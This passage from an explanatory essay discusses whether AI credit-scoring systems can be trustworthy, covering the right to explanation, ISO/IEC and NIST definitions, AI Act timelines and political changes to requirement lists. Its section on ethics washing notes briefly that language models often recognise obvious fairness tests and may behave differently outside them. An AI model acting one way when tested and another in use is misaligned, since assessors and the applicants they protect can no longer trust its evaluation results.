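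| Fact replaced | Estimated risk | Bank refuses above 40% | Bank refuses above 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | Refused | Refused |
| Debts | 32% | Approved | Approved |
| Income | 34% | Approved | Approved |
| Neighbourhood | 44% | Refused | Approved |

If the limit is 40 per cent, the bank can tell her truthfully that she would probably have got the loan with ordinary debts, and that a different neighbourhood would probably have made no difference. Knowing about the debts is useful because she may be able to pay some of them off. But the neighbourhood still raised her estimated risk by 6 points, which would have mattered for an applicant closer to the limit. It would have mattered for her too if the limit had been 45 per cent.

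So an explanation can meet an applicant's own needs and still leave out what an investigator of discrimination most wants to know. The ruling partly deals with this by requiring the company to say which data it used and how, so the bank would have to mention the neighbourhood even if it hadn't changed the result. But to learn whether the model treats her district unfairly, the applicant would need figures about many other applicants, which an explanation of her own refusal doesn't include.

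### Conflicts with privacy, accuracy and trade secrets

Those other applicants have an interest in privacy. If the bank tells her that it refused her because three self-employed bakers in her postcode had defaulted, she may be able to work out who they are. Checking for discrimination raises the same problem on a larger scale, because it requires data on many people's ethnicity or religion. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, recent amendments to the EU's AI Act give developers more freedom to process such data to detect and correct bias.

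NIST warns that protecting privacy can also make a model less accurate when data are sparse, and that this loss of accuracy can affect decisions about fairness. A bank has the least data about small minorities, so protecting privacy could leave their members with the least accurate scores.

Explanation and accuracy conflict only when a readable model performs worse than an opaque one, and Rudin argues that this is less common than people assume. Even then, comparing the models' error rates can mislead, because some mistakes may be corrected later. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications. An opaque model makes 100 mistakes and a readable one makes 110, and half of each model's mistakes are wrongful refusals. People who wrongly got a loan won't complain, but some of the 55 people the readable model wrongly refused might spot the error in its reasoning. If the bank corrects ten of those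 refusals, or 18 per cent, and reverses no correct ones, both systems end up with 100 mistakes. This assumes that nobody gets the opaque model's refusals corrected, which is plausible if the bank can't say what they were based on.

The law is most specific about conflicts between explanation and trade secrets. A company that considers part of an explanation secret must show that part to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. The CJEU also ruled out national laws that normally deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

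This procedure settles who decides, which the frameworks mostly leave open. The European guidelines say that tensions between principles have no fixed solution. NIST says that an analysis can reveal a trade-off but can't determine how to resolve it, because that depends on the values at stake. Both statements are reasonable, but they leave the first decision to the organisation that built or bought the system. But the legal procedure is slow, and few people would go through it for a €10 phone contract. The Vienna court sent its questions to the CJEU in February 2022, waited three years for an answer, and then still had to decide the case.

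### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

The AI Act contains a second right, which covers high-risk systems such as those used for credit scoring. Someone who suffers a significant adverse effect from a decision based on such a system can ask the organisation that used it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

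The AI Act's right to an explanation is useful mainly when a person made the final decision. A loan officer who considers a score along with several other things may not be "drawing strongly" on it, so the applicant may have no claim to an explanation under the GDPR but could still have one under the AI Act. The Act is also closer to Robbins than to *AI4People* in one respect, because it requires the organisation to explain a particular decision and the system's part in it, but not to make the whole system intelligible.

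It is unclear whether she can use this right yet. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* points out that the amendments adopted that summer kept this date and postponed only certain obligations. The postponed rules are in Chapter III of the Act, as Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explained when the change was still a proposal, and for credit scoring they now start on 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter, so it appears to apply already. But Chapter III also contains the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. A bank could argue that until those rules take effect, no credit-scoring program legally counts as high-risk, so the bank has nothing to explain. Until a court rejects that argument, a refused applicant in the EU has a stronger claim under the GDPR.

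## Whether meeting the requirements makes a system trustworthy

A bank could explain every refusal accurately, pass a bias audit and meet every requirement on the European or American list, and an applicant might still ask whether its scoring program deserves her trust. Meeting the requirements settles her question only if they are together enough to make a system trustworthy. To judge that, we need a definition of "trustworthy" that doesn't depend on the list, and international standards bodies have tried to supply one.

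### Trustworthiness as meeting expectations

ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), an information technology vocabulary, defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". Stakeholders are, roughly, the people and organisations with an interest in a product. ISO and IEC are organisations through which national bodies agree on technical standards. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Trustworthiness* (2026), a page about the responsible working group, traces the wording to 2019, when a predecessor of the group collected other committees' contributions and looked for what these had in common.

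The definition applies to organisations and data as well as to products. Its notes list 15 characteristics as examples, from accuracy to usability, and say that which ones matter depends on the setting. Fairness and explainability aren't among the 15, but the definition can still cover them if people expect them, as a bank's customers may well do.

Expecting something can mean predicting it or demanding it. Kant's neighbours expected his walk in the first sense, and a patient expects honesty from her physician in the second. If "expectations" means predictions, a system can become trustworthy just because people get used to it. Suppose a benefits office replaces its telephone staff with software that cuts off one caller in three. After a year, callers expect this and allow time to ring twice. The software now meets their expectations, and anyone can verify this from the call records, but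 it works no better than on its first day.

Reading "expectations" as demands is better, though people can also demand too little. Someone who has never received a reason for a refusal may not think to ask for one.

Stakeholders can also want incompatible things. Suppose the bank expects a credit score to mean the same in Districts A and B, and residents expect equal error rates. If base rates differ between the districts, no realistic program can satisfy both. Taken strictly, the definition then implies that no credit score is trustworthy in such cases.

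Some expectations are also unjust. For example, landlords who don't want tenants with foreign names could use screening software that reliably rejects such applicants, and could check that it does. A defender of the definition can reply that the rejected applicants are stakeholders too, and the software doesn't meet their expectations. But neither does a program that rejects people for not paying their rent meet the expectations of the people it rejects. To explain why only the first group's complaint counts, the defender has to say that only *legitimate* expectations matter, which requires a moral standard that the definition doesn't contain.

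A technical committee might reasonably say that ethics isn't its job, since the working group's 124 registered members from 20 countries would struggle to agree on a theory of justice. Someone else would then have to decide whose expectations count. The group's formal partners include the European Commission and the World Economic Forum but no consumer organisation, although consumers may be represented through the national bodies. A longer standard on the concepts behind trustworthiness, ISO/IEC 31303, became a draft for ballot in 2026.

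### Whether an unverifiable system can be trustworthy

For ISO/IEC, verifying something includes measuring it and demonstrating it with objective evidence. A system that nobody can check therefore isn't trustworthy by the ISO/IEC definition, however well it works. In ordinary usage, a friend can be trustworthy before anyone has tested her.

Self-driving cars show how far apart the two can be. Suppose human drivers are involved in one death per 100 million miles, which is roughly the American rate, and a company wants to show that its car is safer. If the car were exactly as dangerous as a human driver, with a risk of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death would be (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To rule this out with the usual 95 per cent confidence, the company has to drive far enough to bring that chance down to 5 per cent:

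(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05, and so *n* ≈ 3/*r* = 300 million miles

A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would take nearly 14 years to complete the test, and a single death would prolong it. But if the car is safer than a human driver at the end, and nobody has altered it, it was equally safe on the first day, before people knew that it was.

ISO/IEC seem to have noticed a similar point about safety. They took their definition of safety from an older standard, where it began "expectation that a system", and changed this to "property of a system". This made safety a fact about the system instead of somebody's view of it, but they didn't make the same change for trustworthiness.

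There is still a practical case for including verification, because standards exist so that buyers can compare products and inspectors can test them, and neither can use a property that nobody can demonstrate. But requirements will then tend towards whatever is easy to measure. It seems clearer to call the untested car "unverified" and leave open whether it is trustworthy. A cautious passenger would treat the car the same way if it were called "untrustworthy", but she would understand from "unverified" that more evidence could change the answer.

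### Signs of trustworthiness and what it consists in

*What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence (Extended Abstract)*, a 2024 paper by the philosophers Purves, Sturm and Madock, distinguishes *criteria* for trustworthiness from an *analysis* of it. Fairness, accountability and transparency are criteria, which help people recognise a trustworthy AI system. An analysis would identify the features that make a system trustworthy, which no system could be trustworthy without. Similarly, a hallmark is a good sign that a ring is gold, but some gold has no hallmark and a forger can stamp one on brass. What makes the ring gold is the element it is made of.

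They object that people who publish lists of criteria haven't explained why meeting those criteria makes a system, or the organisation using it, worthy of trust. They think a system could conceivably lack transparency, accountability or fairness and still be trustworthy.

They also think existing accounts face a dilemma. Some restrict trustworthiness to full moral agents, so that "trustworthy AI" is nonsense, and others reduce it to reliability, so that a good hammer would qualify. Purves and colleagues look for a middle way in the trust that people place in institutions. They treat an AI system as a complex system spread across an organisation, and call it trustworthy if it has three features:

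1. It is competent at its task.
2. It responds to the morally important facts about the situation in which people use it.
3. It publicly provides evidence of its competence and responsiveness.

The second condition matters most. The hospital risk score, for example, was accurate but failed this condition because it responded to patients' costs rather than to how ill they were.

The same condition helps explain the claim that an unfair system could be trustworthy, at least if "unfair" means failing a particular measure of fairness. The bank's score, for example, fails the measure of equal error rates across Districts A and B. A bank that knew this, weighed the harm of wrongly refusing people, and gave borderline applicants a second review might still be responding properly to the facts. It is harder to see how a system that was unfair in every sense could meet the condition.

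The third condition requires a system to provide public evidence, though the system apparently needn't be transparent. These claims are consistent if "transparent" means that people can see how the model works. A hospital, for example, could publish the results of a clinical trial of a program without anyone understanding how the program works. But a friend needn't publish anything to be trustworthy, and it isn't obvious why a bank's program must. Perhaps the bank owes people evidence because it has power over strangers who can't get to know it as friends do. If so, a bank that hides good results is failing to meet an obligation.

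Purves and colleagues limit their analysis to "qualification problems", where someone decides whether a person qualifies for a benefit or a burden, such as a loan or a prison sentence. Under that limit, a self-driving car could be called safe or unsafe, but the question of whether it is trustworthy would not apply. Many people would find that strange, and most trustworthy AI frameworks cover self-driving cars.

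The analysis requires someone to decide which facts are morally important, just as ISO/IEC's definition requires someone to decide which expectations are legitimate. But the analysis makes that question explicit, and an auditor can test part of the answer by rerunning applications with one fact changed.

### Combining seven scores

Even people who agree on the criteria may disagree about how to combine them. The table gives invented scores out of ten for two credit-scoring programs on NIST's seven characteristics.

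| Characteristic | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | 9 | 7 |
| Safe | 9 | 7 |
| Secure and resilient | 9 | 6 |
| Accountable and transparent | 8 | 7 |
| Explainable and interpretable | 8 | 6 |
| Privacy-enhanced | 9 | 7 |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | 5 | 7 |
| **Average** | **8.1** | **6.7** |
| **Lowest score** | **5** | **6** |

A is better on average and B has the better lowest score. Giving fairness more weight doesn't easily change the first result. If fairness gets a share *w* of the total weight and the other six characteristics divide the rest equally, the weighted averages are

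A: 8.67(1 − *w*) + 5*w*

B: 6.67(1 − *w*) + 7*w*

They are equal when *w* is one half. A buyer who ranks the programs by weighted average will therefore choose B only if she thinks fairness matters more than the other six combined.

NIST seems to favour the lowest score when it calls trustworthiness "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", though it doesn't offer this as a formula. The lowest score does matter, since excellent security doesn't help an applicant whom a program refuses because of her district. But if only the lowest score counted, a third program that scored 5 on everything would tie with A, although it is worse in six respects and better in none. NIST also notes that all seven characteristics rarely apply in the same setting. Software that sorts bolts, for example, handles no personal data, so someone must decide that its privacy score doesn't count before looking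 for the lowest.

A bigger problem is that the ranking depends on which fairness measure the assessor chooses, and a reader of the final number would never see that choice. Suppose Program A is the bank's program for Districts A and B. It approves 40 per cent of applicants in one district and 80 per cent in the other, and the ratio of these rates gives it 5 out of 10 for fairness. If the assessor compared wrongful refusals instead, the rates would be 36 and 8.6 per cent, and subtracting the gap from 100 per cent would give a score of 7.3. Testing only calibration would give it 10. With either of these higher scores, Program A beats Program B on the lowest score as well as on the average, whatever B gets for fairness, because B still has a 6 for security.

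Thresholds avoid some of this. A regulator can set a minimum for each characteristic, so that high scores elsewhere can't make up for a failure, and let buyers choose among the programs that pass. If every minimum is 5, both programs pass and a buyer may prefer A, but raising the fairness minimum to 6 leaves only B. The regulator still has to defend the numbers. NIST openly leaves the metrics and thresholds to human judgement, so two companies can apply its framework to the same program and reach opposite conclusions.

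### Acceptable risk in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act works largely by thresholds. It bans some uses of AI, imposes requirements on high-risk systems, and leaves most others alone. A company that sells a high-risk system must reduce the system's risks until the company judges the remaining risks "acceptable".

In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2023), Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that the EU has confused trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. Experts can judge a risk acceptable without asking the people who bear it, and those people may have other reasons for distrust, such as their past dealings with the authority that uses the system. After reviewing research on trust in public-sector AI, they conclude that the EU can't be confident that this approach will produce trust. They also warn that people may trust systems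 more or less than they should.

An overall judgement of risk can also hide who bears the risk. Suppose a program wrongly refuses 100 of 10,000 applicants. Its maker might call that acceptable, but might reconsider after learning that 90 of the 100 lived in one district.

In the Act's defence, no law can require zero risk, and regulators have to draw a line somewhere between products that companies may and may not sell. The Act's concept of risk is also fairly broad, covering fundamental rights as well as health and safety. So the criticism applies more to the word "trustworthy" than to the rules. A law that promised only "AI with acceptable risks" would be much less open to it.

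Technical standards will largely determine what counts as acceptable. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, without giving a figure. In 2023 the European Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to fill in such details in ten areas, including risk management, data quality and human oversight. Once the Commission has accepted a standard and published a reference to it, the law presumes that a company following the standard meets the requirements that the standard covers. One of the planned standards is titled "AI trustworthiness framework". Its first part deals with logging, transparency and human oversight, but a program could be logged perfectly and still not deserve trust.

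The standards are late. The original deadline was April 2025, and a draft on quality management, one of the first to get so far, went out for public comment that October. The delay was a main reason for postponing the rules. The current timetable is:

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses, such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models |
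| 2 August 2026 | Most other provisions |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts |

Until December 2027, a bank that calls its credit-scoring program "compliant with the AI Act" is mostly describing preparations to comply. Even after that date, the companies that make these programs will check their own compliance, without an outside inspector.

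### Ethics washing and passing the test

Thomas Metzinger objected to the motives behind the European guidelines. In a newspaper article of April 2019, he accused industry of "ethics washing", meaning that it cultivated ethical debates to put off effective regulation. He and a colleague on the expert group had spent months drafting "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. These included lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. Many of the industry members insisted on removing the phrase, he wrote, and the published guidelines referred only to "critical concerns".

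His account is evidence that the European list was partly the result of bargaining, but his prediction about regulation has proved less accurate. The AI Act now bans social scoring, with large penalties for violations. It excludes military systems, so it does not cover his other example. Voluntary ethics may have delayed the law and may also have supplied much of its vocabulary. It is hard to know which effect was greater.

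If trust requires goodwill or commitment, as some people think, compliance alone can't make a company trustworthy. A company might meet every requirement only because it fears a fine, and stop complying if inspections stopped. On this view, trust is a moral relationship, and such a company has no regard for the people who depend on it. One reply is that applicants mostly need the company to behave well, and the threat of fines may secure this more dependably than kindness would. This is a good reply for situations the requirements cover, but it doesn't help in situations that no one foresaw when writing them, where a company that cares about its customers will act differently from one that only follows the rules.

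Volkswagen's diesel cars show what can happen when passing the test is the only aim. For several years before 2015, the company sold cars whose software detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only then, so the cars passed but kept polluting on the road. Differences between behaviour in tests and in ordinary use arise more easily with AI systems, even without a dishonest engineer. As the hiring experiments showed, language models often recognise an obvious fairness test, so an assessor who uses only such tests can't tell whether the models behave the same way elsewhere.

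### When the model changes after the assessment

An assessment describes a system as it was on a particular day. Software companies often change their products, and a bank that builds its scoring on another company's model may not control when that model changes.

Suppose an auditor examines a program in January and finds that it gets 10 per cent of applications wrong overall and 12 per cent of those from self-employed people, who make up a tenth of applicants. In March the developer releases an update and reports an improvement because the overall error rate has fallen to 9 per cent. But the rate for self-employed people has risen to 20 per cent. The overall rate still fell because the rate for everyone else dropped from about 9.8 to 7.8 per cent. The January certificate is still accurate for the January version, but the updated version has replaced it.

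The AI Act deals with this by requiring a company to reassess a high-risk system after a substantial modification. A modification is substantial if the company hadn't planned for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Changes that the company planned for and documented in advance don't count, which allows for systems that go on learning in use. This is sensible, since having to reassess a system after every small correction would discourage companies from making corrections. The weakness is that the company usually decides whether its change affects compliance, and in the example it would have to look at self-employed applicants separately to find out.

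Assessing how a company manages changes may therefore be more useful than assessing any single version of its system. ISO/IEC's definition allows for this because it also applies to organisations. An organisation that tests every update on each group of applicants, and withdraws any that perform badly, gives people a reason for confidence that still applies when the model changes. A system can also go out of date without being changed. A score built on repayment records from a period of low unemployment may be badly wrong in a recession, so the company has to keep checking it.

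### Lists that change with the government

The lists also change, sometimes for political reasons. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the notes in *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* include his instruction to review what agencies had done under it. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework. The same day, Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, which in effect added two requirements to the government's list.

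Since then the government has changed the name of the technology. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order of 29 September, directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" or "SI". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. NIST complied quickly. Its web page *Super intelligence* (2017) predates the new name and was last edited the day after the order. In December, Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still wrote "AI".

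The new name could mislead people about which systems the government means. As Giella explains, "superintelligence" usually refers to a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities, whereas NIST's framework covers programs as simple as one that calculates a credit score. A bank's customer who reads that "super intelligence" assessed her application may also trust the result more than she should, since an impressive name doesn't warrant trust any more than a professional-looking screen does.

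On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft of its "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0" for public comment. It succeeds the 2023 framework and keeps the four activities that framework was organised around: govern, map, measure and manage.

The 2023 text describes fairness as including "concerns for equality and equity", so the Action Plan, read literally, would apply to the description of one of the seven characteristics. Suppose a future list left fairness out. Program A's lowest score would rise from 5, its score for fairness, to 8, and it would easily beat Program B. Its code would be unchanged, and residents of District A would still face the same refusals. If trustworthiness simply *is* meeting the current list, the program would have become more trustworthy, which is hard to believe. This is a good reason to treat the items on a list as criteria, which can be better or worse signs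 of trustworthiness but don't determine what it is.

Governments may still be right to change the lists. Wing's additions for AI were also changes, and most people would call them improvements. Elected governments may also properly decide how much weight a public authority gives to privacy or economic growth. But a government that removes a requirement should be able to explain why a system that fails it deserves as much trust as one that meets it. If the requirement is fairness in lending, the government would have to give that explanation to the people in District A who would have repaid their loans.
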